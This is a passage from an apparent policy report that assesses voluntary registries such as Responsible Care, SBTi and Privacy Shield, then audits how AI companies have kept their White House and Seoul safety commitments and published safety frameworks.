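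The recipients were unusually stubborn. Their names were already public, and those in Kentucky had owed the money for an average of 2.7 years. People who would pay at the first threat of publicity had probably done so long before. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making an existing list a little more visible, and creating a list could have a larger effect. The recipients were also individuals, and a company's managers may not feel personally ashamed when the company breaks a promise.

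### Whether pledges weaken support for regulation

A company may also want to be on a list in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether this works. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how this changed their support for government regulation. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

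Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek tougher regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. In an earlier version of the study, Malhotra and colleagues found the effect only when nearly all companies joined, so it is unclear how much a partial list achieves. The Paris Call, which lacks Google and Meta, might reassure voters less than a list of every major developer.

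If these results apply to AI, companies, including those that never signed, gain from a pledge as long as the public and officials believe in it, whether or not anyone keeps it. Removing a signatory would damage that belief by showing that at least one company had failed and by making the list incomplete. The other signatories would therefore have a reason to want the offender to stay on the list, even though the theory of clubs suggests that they should want it removed to protect their shared reputation.

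Delisting could warn legislators that a voluntary scheme is not working, but no one has tested this directly. Malhotra and colleagues studied how people respond when companies join a programme, and people may respond differently when a registrar removes a company.

Less support for regulation is not always bad. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites work suggesting that self-regulation can sometimes avoid the costs of making and enforcing laws, but only if companies keep their promises. A registry that publishes only signatures could therefore do harm by reducing people's interest in regulation without letting them check whether companies are keeping their pledges.

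### Publicity and AI companies

Economists could not run a study like Amer's on the current AI lists, because there are too few companies. Suppose a large company's share price swings by about 1.5 percentage points a day for reasons that market movements don't explain. Over five days, these swings add up to about 3.4 points. In an average over 100 unrelated companies, the typical error shrinks to about 0.3 points, so a fall of 1.6 per cent stands out clearly. With the six signatories of the White House accord, the error would be about 1.4 points, and the same fall could easily be chance. The actual error would be larger, because technology shares tend to rise and fall together and some AI developers have no publicly traded shares.

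The effect is also harder to detect in large companies. If delisting cost a $3 trillion company $3 billion in lost contracts, its share price would fall by 0.1 per cent, too little to distinguish from normal daily movements. Akyildirim and colleagues found that larger drug companies suffered smaller percentage falls after bad news. One cannot apply Amer's 1.6 per cent directly to a $3 trillion company, since that would imply a $48 billion loss for a late report.

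Investors can influence a developer even if its shares are not publicly traded and have no daily price. They can ask about a missing safety framework before they provide more money, much as the coalition asked Compact members about missing reports. But they may also be the people pressing hardest for a quick release. The event studies and the letters provide no evidence on which is more common, because both dealt with publicly traded companies.

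Employees may be a more promising audience. Johnson's results depended on workers who had the power to make demands, and skilled AI researchers have some of that power if competitors want to hire them. Johnson told the American Economic Association that workers at companies such as Google already use social media to publicise their employers' bad practices. But OSHA's press releases concerned dangers to the workers themselves. Researchers at an AI company may care less about a breach that puts strangers at risk, or may own shares that would lose value if the company delayed a model.

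Business customers could respond too, as Starbucks did, especially if their own contracts or insurance referred to the list. They would need to know what the delisted company had done wrong. OSHA's press releases described particular hazards, such as missing guardrails, so readers could easily judge how serious they were. A delisting notice that cited only "non-compliance" would give customers far less to act on than one that named the AI model, the test the company had skipped and the commitment that required it.

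## Registries with audits, entry reviews or legal penalties

The Global Compact keeps any business that files its yearly report, whatever the report contains. Other registrars ask for more. The American chemical industry's trade association requires audits, and the UK's Financial Reporting Council rejects weak applicants. The Science Based Targets initiative labels companies whose climate commitments have lapsed. The US government can bring a case against a company that falsely claims to be on its data-transfer list. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance set targets and deadlines for its members, but the largest ones left, as any member was free to do at any time.

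### Audits in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with the Responsible Care programme, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions limits, so each company chose its own targets.

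King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes an industry association that enforced its programme lightly, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each member company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

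King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and tracked how far each company was above or below that level.

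Members were dirtier than their competitors when the programme began, and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, but that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that membership slowed companies' improvement is therefore weak, and there is no sign that membership sped it up.

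The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the average yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme, which would have shielded members from pressure to improve. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were. A later study, which corrected for companies' choice to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent between 1988 and 2001.

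The programme looks better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a drop of 69.3 per cent. That estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by making companies more likely to join. The assumption may not hold, because a company under such pressure might also modernise its plants and make them safer. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants.

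Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year, which may be why safety improved when pollution did not. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, so managers have reason to copy a safer method as soon as they learn of one. They have less reason to copy a cleaner method, because much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a system for setting environmental goals and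 measuring progress towards them. A company does not have to bring its emissions below any particular level to pass.

Certification seems to have changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

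In the emissions study's preliminary draft from December 2013, average emissions from members' plants and other plants fell by about the same percentage after 2005. The gap between the two groups still narrowed by about 58,000 pounds, because members' plants emitted more to begin with and an equal percentage cut removed more pounds from them. That narrowing could explain why Berliner and Prakash cited a 2013 version of the study as evidence that members began to pollute less than non-members once auditors arrived. Vidovic and colleagues found hints of a larger effect in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have needed longer to work.

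The case against audits is weaker for two other reasons. By 2002, laws covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so auditors had less to change. The draft also excluded plants that moved in or out of the programme, so its comparison could not have detected whether the prospect of an audit drove badly run companies to resign, which would have made the list more accurate.

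Vidovic and colleagues also cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. The chemical association modelled its certification on that standard. But companies usually seek ISO 14001 by choice, so certified plants may have done better partly because of the kind of company that volunteers for an audit.

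What an audit examines may matter more than whether one takes place. A chemical company with high emissions could pass an audit because its management system is well run. The external auditor in the White House accord would also assess a company's controls, which could be good on paper even if the company released a dangerous model.

### Entry reviews under the UK Stewardship Code

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees accounting and audit in the UK, keeps the list of signatories to the UK Stewardship Code. The code dates from 2010 and asks asset managers, pension funds and other investors to monitor the companies they own shares in, vote at shareholder meetings and press for changes where needed. In the early years, an investor could join by publishing a statement of how it followed the code.

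Many of these statements were poor. In November 2016 the FRC sorted nearly 300 signatories into tiers by the quality of their statements. More than 120 reached Tier 1, compared with about 40 when the exercise began, because many investors improved their statements after the FRC told them what was wrong. Asset managers in Tier 3, the lowest, had six months to improve or be removed from the list of signatories. By August 2017 about 20 of them had withdrawn, and the FRC abolished the tier.

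Grading clearly changed what investors wrote. But in 2018 Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government, concluded that the code was not working in practice. He wanted the FRC to judge investors by what they achieved rather than by their policy statements, and to consider abolishing the code if that proved impossible.

The FRC then rewrote the code and began to review applicants before listing them. Under the 2020 version, an investor had to report what it had done over the past year and the results. The FRC rejected 64 of the 189 applications for its first list, published in September 2021. Investors could improve their reports and reapply, and by March 2022 the FRC had added 74 names to the original 125.

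A registrar can refuse an applicant more easily than it can remove a member, because it does not have to show that a company broke a promise, or take away a listing that the company has already advertised. Applicants also have a reason to cooperate, because a better report will get them onto the list. The FRC published only the names of successful applicants, so investors could fail without much embarrassment, although journalists noticed which well-known firms were missing.

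However, the FRC judged reports without auditing the meetings and votes they described. A large investor with skilled writers could have an advantage, much as large companies do in the Global Compact. There seems to be no controlled study of whether accepted investors later voted differently from those the FRC refused. The FRC also eased its pressure on signatories when it introduced another version of the code for 2026, promising not to remove any existing signatory during the first year.

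### Labels on lapsed climate promises

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity whose partners include the Global Compact, checks whether companies' targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions are ambitious enough to fit international climate goals. A company first promises to set a target, then has 24 months to submit one.

Until early 2023, the SBTi deleted companies from its list if they missed the deadline. Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, recovered the deleted names from monthly archived copies. Anyone using only the current list could have missed up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years.

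The SBTi now keeps late companies on the list and labels them "Commitment Removed". It announced the change in November 2022 and offered a six-month grace period, according to S&P Global. SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) acknowledges that some companies used that time to withdraw without a label. The compliance condition would predict that companies avoid public removal in this way.

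The largest batch of labels came on 7 March 2024. Between 2019 and 2021, 1,045 companies had joined a campaign to set climate targets, and many had promised a net-zero target, which means cutting almost all emissions and offsetting the rest. SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) says that SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies that day. The full report counts 235 within the campaign and mentions a few outside it, which probably explains the difference.

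The SBTi acted against well-known companies. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* lists Microsoft, Unilever, Diageo, Procter & Gamble and Marks & Spencer, and The Invading Sea (2024) adds Walmart. The SBTi's record is better evidence than the Global Compact's that a registrar will act against very large companies, although the SBTi could lose these companies and still have thousands of other participants.

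Companies received the label for not submitting a net-zero plan in time, not for failing to cut emissions. About 60 per cent of the 239 companies still had a near-term target. Some told the SBTi that they had lost track of their promises when staff left, or had not understood what they had signed. Others struggled with emissions from their suppliers and from customers' use of their products. In the SBTi's survey, 54 per cent of companies ranked these emissions as a barrier to setting a net-zero target.

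Microsoft's *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) stated that the removal "in no way impacts" the company's pursuit of its goals, and cited the company's approved near-term target. Customers who read both the registry's label and this statement could not easily tell whether Microsoft was doing worse than before.

Of the 62 companies that had missed the deadline and answered the SBTi's feedback form, 92 per cent still intended to submit targets. But only 17 of the 239, or 7 per cent, had an approved net-zero target about a year later, according to a count by the media group Trellis, reported in RECCESSARY's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*. Some of the others may have been waiting for the SBTi to check their plans, since many companies had complained about delays.

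Companies also had alternatives, and a removed company loses less if it can point to its place on a list with easier requirements. Carrefour, the French retailer, told Trellis that a different body had approved its targets, which exclude emissions from its supply chain. Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever take part in the Climate Pledge, an initiative launched by Amazon that lets companies rely much more on buying carbon offsets.

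Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart were also waiting to see how the SBTi would revise its rules. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* reports that the final version made long-term net-zero targets optional. The SBTi may have had good reasons, since it wanted companies to concentrate on near-term cuts. But a company that had ignored the label now had much less reason to keep its promise. The revision also tightened other requirements. Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published* reports that the highest level of a company's management must now approve its targets. This makes it harder for a board to claim it was unaware of them.

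Investors gave companies little reason to worry about the label. *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices*, published in The Regulatory Review, found little evidence that joining the SBTi affected the share prices of large American companies. It did not study removal, but if joining doesn't raise a company's share price, removal is unlikely to lower it much.

It is harder to establish whether SBTi targets reduce emissions. Kaspereit's survey of the research includes one estimate that companies with targets emit 4 to 15 per cent less, and another that companies that made commitments cut their emissions, but with a small overall effect. The survey also cites Berg and colleagues, who found no evidence of a reduction after accounting for assurance, an outside check of a company's reported emissions. After obtaining assurance, companies cut their emissions relative to their size by 3.3 per cent.

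Berg and colleagues, like several other research teams, took their list of companies from a single date. These lists omitted companies that had already dropped out, which had probably done worse than those that stayed. This can make membership look more effective than it was. None of these studies measured the label's own effect on emissions.

A label is also of limited use if the company can keep advertising the promise. A critic of the system told RNZ (2025) that at least one New Zealand business was still promoting its SBTi commitment without saying it had expired.

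### How deception law attaches to a public promise

The US government can take legal action against that kind of claim. The US Department of Commerce keeps a list of companies that may receive personal data from the European Union without separate legal arrangements for each transfer. It set up the first version, Safe Harbor, in 2000, replaced it with Privacy Shield in 2016, and launched the current Data Privacy Framework in 2023. The EU's highest court struck down both earlier versions, mainly because of US government surveillance rather than misconduct by the listed companies.

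Joining is voluntary. To join, a company must publicly declare that it follows a set of privacy principles, and it must renew its certification every year. The declaration exposes it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. The ban does not oblige any company to make a promise, but it applies to what the company tells its customers once it has made one. A typical case goes as follows:

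1. A company states in its online privacy policy that it takes part in the framework and follows the principles.
2. The statement becomes false, because the company lets its certification lapse or breaks one of the principles. Sometimes it was false from the start, because the company never finished applying.
3. The Department of Commerce removes a lapsed company from the list and can refer it to the FTC. FTC staff can also compare privacy policies with the list themselves.
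4. The FTC considers whether the statement is likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and whether it is "material", meaning likely to affect the customer's decisions. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.
5. The FTC issues a complaint. The company usually settles by accepting an order, often for 20 years, that forbids it to misrepresent its participation in such programmes.
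6. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

A company usually is not fined for the original false statement. The main threat is the order, which makes the company's voluntary promise legally binding.

In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network, Buzz, in breach of its privacy promises and the Safe Harbor principles. Google accepted a 20-year order. In 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of the charges concerned Google's claim to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, so the FTC could use a voluntary code against a company that had claimed to follow it. The payment equalled about four hours of Google's revenue that year, so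 it is doubtful that the money alone would have deterred anyone.

Most cases are simpler. The first three under Privacy Shield, in September 2017, involved companies that had claimed to be certified without completing the process. The FTC could show this with little more than the list and each company's privacy policy. Breaches of the Privacy Shield principles take much longer to investigate because the evidence is inside the company.

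Enforcement did not make false claims of Safe Harbor membership rare, at least in the early years. Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia counted 206 organisations making such claims in 2008, before the FTC had brought any cases, and 427 in 2013, after it had brought several. The Safe Harbor list had roughly doubled, so the rate of false claims may not have risen. Companies had little reason to fear enforcement because they were unlikely to be caught and would not be fined if they were.

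Two other rules address problems that the voluntary registries left unsolved. The Department of Commerce publishes a record of the companies it has removed, with the reasons. A company that leaves, even by resigning, must keep protecting the data it received as a member for as long as it holds that data.

Deception law works best on specific statements of fact, such as "We are certified," which is either true or false. The FTC would struggle to show that a vague statement like "We take safety seriously" misled anyone. A company can also remove a risky statement from its website before it becomes false, so the threat of enforcement may lead companies to promise less. That would help customers rely on the promises that remain, but it would not by itself improve companies' conduct.

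### The banks that left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, hosted by a United Nations body, began in April 2021 with 43 banks and later had more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions caused by their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. They had 18 months to set their first targets for 2030, which had to be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

Banks could leave the alliance at any time, and leaving became attractive once Republican politicians in the United States began to attack it. State officials threatened members with antitrust investigations and the loss of government business. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024. The other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month, and large Canadian and Japanese banks left soon afterwards. Verdantix's *Net Zero Rollback Tracker* describes these exits as part of a wider corporate retreat from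 climate promises.

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement that their targets match the 1.5°C limit. HSBC still left in July, followed by Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays explained that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance closed in October and left its guidance available to any bank.

The benefit of membership, V in the compliance condition, had probably fallen below zero for the American banks, because belonging now lost them business and caused them legal trouble. Weaker targets could not fix that. These banks were not leaving to escape an audit or an expected delisting. Each exit also made membership less valuable to the banks that stayed, as the theory of club goods suggests when the best-known members leave.

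The exits may have changed lending less than one would expect from the headlines. In a 2024 paper for the European Central Bank, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez compared euro-area loans by banks with and without net-zero commitments. Committed banks did not reduce lending to the industries they had promised to help decarbonise any more than other banks did. Kaspereit cites Kacperczyk and Peydró, who found instead that companies with large carbon footprints received less credit after their banks had made commitments through the SBTi. That study covered only 28 committed banks, in the years before the alliance existed. Some banks did drop their goals after leaving, including Wells Fargo, which abandoned its 2050 target within three months.

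### Which features go with changed conduct

| Registry | Feature | What the registrar did | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Compulsory audits from 2005 | Required certification every three years | Audits had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
| UK Stewardship Code | Review before entry | Refused 64 of 189 applicants in 2021 | Better statements after the 2016 grading; effect on investing unknown |
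| Science Based Targets initiative | Public label for lapsed promises | Labelled 239 companies in March 2024 | 17 had approved net-zero targets a year later; effect on emissions unknown |
| US data-transfer list | False claims can be illegal | Removed lapsed companies; the FTC brought cases | False claims stayed common up to 2013; effect on privacy unknown |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Free exit | Loosened its rules, then closed | No detectable effect of commitments on lending in the euro area |

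Companies changed most readily when the registrar asked for written statements. British investors, for example, improved their statements when the FRC began grading those statements. There is no comparable evidence that a registry's rule led companies to make expensive changes. Responsible Care's effect on accidents comes closest to an exception, but it appeared before the association required any audits, so it supports the learning view better than the incentive view.

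Auditors' checks of management systems at certified chemical plants made no measurable difference, while companies that paid someone to check their emissions figures later reduced their emissions slightly. Checking results may plausibly work better than checking procedures, but these companies chose to pay for the checks and may already have been planning cuts.

The five registries were chosen for their differences, so they cannot show which feature matters. They cover unrelated industries, operated in different political conditions, and ask for promises that differ greatly in cost. American politicians might have attacked the banking alliance just as hard if it had required audits. Only Responsible Care offers a comparison of members and non-members before and after a rule changed, and new laws were changing that industry over the same years. "Unknown" in the table means that nobody has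 measured an effect, not that studies found none.

Wider reviews suggest that government backing helps. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews research on voluntary environmental programmes in several countries. The programmes worked best where officials had the resources to verify companies' claims and could credibly threaten regulation, but even then the effects were small. King reaches a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) and adds that the more successful programmes often use outside parties to check compliance.

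King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which inspects its members' plants. It twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. There are also few leading AI developers, but each has to worry that a competitor will release a better model while it is still testing its own.

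## Audits of AI companies against their commitments

Several groups of researchers have checked what AI companies did after signing the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. They had little or no access to the companies' internal records, so they worked mainly from documents the companies had chosen to publish.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase quoted from the text. For example, the companies had promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. This promise became three questions, one each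 on secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

The researchers accepted only evidence the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and usage policies, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

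Two team members independently answered every question for every company. They gave the same answer to 363 of the 480 questions, or 75.6 per cent, whereas two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' wording, since a promise to work on "protecting children" does not specify how much protection is enough. The team gave a company credit for doing a reasonable minimum, even if it was also doing something that contradicted the commitment. For example, Meta earned the point on children for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

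### One promise, from wording to score

In the fourth commitment, companies promised to reward people who report weaknesses in their AI systems. They could set up bounties, contests or prizes, or extend an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding software flaws.

One of the 30 questions covers the second option. A company earned the point if it had expanded its existing bounty programme to include AI systems and had said so publicly. Adobe scored 1 because it had announced that its programme now covered Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce also had a bounty programme and cited it as evidence that it was keeping the commitment, but it scored 0 because it did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems.

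The zero means only that the researchers found no public statement that Salesforce pays people who find flaws in its AI, though it may well do so.

The rubric is also stricter than this commitment, which joins the two options with "or". Wang and colleagues gave a point for each option, so Adobe received half marks for a commitment it seems to have kept. They found that eight of the 16 companies had done at least one. If either option had been enough for full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50 per cent instead of 34.

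### High and low scores

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | One of the questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Can people check whether the company's tools made an image? | 92% |
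| Public reporting | Has the company published its safety evaluations? | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Does it give its trust and safety team real authority? | 55% |
| Sharing information | Does it share non-public information with government? | 53% |
| Testing by deliberate attack | Do outside experts try to make the model misbehave? | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Does it help citizens understand AI? | 35% |
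| Reports from outsiders | Does its bug bounty cover AI? | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Does it limit who can reach the weights? | 23% |

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 23 per cent in their detailed results but 17 per cent in their summary. The difference comes from Palantir, which, as far as they knew, does not build frontier models. It received full marks by default in the detailed results but seems to count as zero in the summary. Ten other companies scored zero.

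A company's silence about security is the easiest to excuse, because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. But the excuse is only partial, since at least one company that does build such models had published enough to earn each of the three points.

The watermarking score is high partly because eight companies that made no audio or images received all four points automatically. Without those points, Cohere's overall score would fall from 43 to 35 per cent.

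The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. The two comparisons largely overlap, because all six members signed in July. The seventh July signatory, Inflection AI, was outside the forum and scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Signing early therefore probably explains little of the difference by itself. Most of the forum's members are very large companies, which have more staff to write documents that earn points.

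The scores also don't show whether signing changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before July 2023 or any company that never signed.

### When silence is closer to a breach

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish information. A company could fulfill the other seven and still score zero on them.

A missing document is better evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to report publicly. All 16 companies had described their flagship models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published evaluations of severe safety risks.

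The other 11 did not necessarily break the commitment. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then available, and some of the flagships probably did not qualify. Microsoft was scored on Phi-4, a fairly small model. The commitment also let companies withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. A registrar would have to settle both points before calling any of these gaps a breach.

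### Who has published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to audit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which names 12 companies that have published a framework. The total was already 12 in the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and was still 12 that December.

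That left eight of the 20 signatories without a framework. The eight include all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only, December 2025 | IBM, Samsung |
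| No framework, June 2026 | Mistral AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) |
| No framework, December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |

Whether to count IBM and Samsung is a matter of judgement. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR did not count either as the framework for severe risks that the Seoul text asks for. A more lenient auditor would count 14 publishers instead of 12.

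The total was probably still 12 in December 2026, but there is little recent evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirms that Mistral and Z.ai had published nothing by 3 June, but it does not cover the other six. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that one of the six, MiniMax, has since held back some capabilities of its new M4 model from the public version. That decision concerns one model, whereas a framework would have to set out how MiniMax makes such decisions. Mistral has also signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for the most capable models, so it may have an unpublished one.

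Ma also reports that DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, published a policy on severe risks around the start of December 2026. The three Chinese signatories had promised to do roughly the same but, as far as is known, had not done so.

Publishing a framework has also become a poorer test of whether companies keep voluntary promises. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so an American company that publishes or updates one now may just be obeying the law. The 2025 count better measures what the Seoul promise achieved, although even then some companies may have been preparing for regulation.

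### What the published frameworks contain

An independent report card went online as the summit in France opened in February 2025. It graded each company's policy mainly on the commitments it contained, and on implementation where there was evidence. Its author found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped, but warned readers not to take the grades too seriously, since they were one person's opinion.

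Some frameworks contained large exceptions. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

In December 2025, METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

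The Seoul text calls for all three, so on a strict reading 6 of the 20 signatories (30 per cent) had published what they promised. That figure may be slightly too low, because the text also allows thresholds that are not based on capabilities, and METR did not count those. It may also be out of date, as the Future of Life Institute reports that four of the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

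In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 frameworks against a higher standard, established practice in risk management. Their criteria included how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company could triple that to 54 per cent by adopting, on every point, the best practice already written into one of the 12 frameworks.

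They also found some commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. Such vagueness limits every audit of conduct, because even an inspector with full access to a company could not show that it had broken one of these commitments.

### Grading conduct as well as paperwork

The AI Safety Index judges companies more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, including safety tests, protection for whistleblowers and harm to users. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

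| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published by June 2026 | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
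| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

The four highest grades went to signatories that had published frameworks, but below them, signing was a poor guide to a company's grade. Mistral, a signatory, came last, and Z.ai, another signatory, scored only 0.01 grade points above Alibaba, which had not signed. xAI received a failing overall grade despite having published a framework.

The index includes journalism and court cases, which Wang and colleagues excluded, so it can cover conduct that a company would prefer not to publicize. But the institute still cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and it acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little.

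It is also only partly an audit of commitments. One heading covers the Seoul commitments, but another covers whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which no company promised at Seoul. Under a third, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey. The institute is not neutral on AI development either. Its chair, Max Tegmark, described AI companies as "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outside experts set the grades, which reduces this problem, but the institute chose the experts and the headings.

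### Why graders disagree

Graders have disagreed even about whether a company has published a framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Z.ai had published its framework and was putting it into practice. A month later, METR listed the company, under its old name, among those that had not published one, and the institute reached the same conclusion in its 2026 index. Perhaps the institute first relied on what Z.ai told it, or counted a document that it later decided was not a framework.

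Ratings of implementation depend heavily on the companies' own answers. In 2025 the institute rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented, citing the company's survey response. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey, and its rating fell to "in progress". Meta returned it, and its rating rose from "not clear" to substantially implemented. Both companies may have changed their practices between the two editions, but changes in their survey responses alone could also explain the new ratings.

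xAI's framework also shows the difference between finding a clause and judging whether it works. METR counted it among the nine with conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute objected that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. A framework can contain a sentence about halting without specifying who must act on it, so both may be right.

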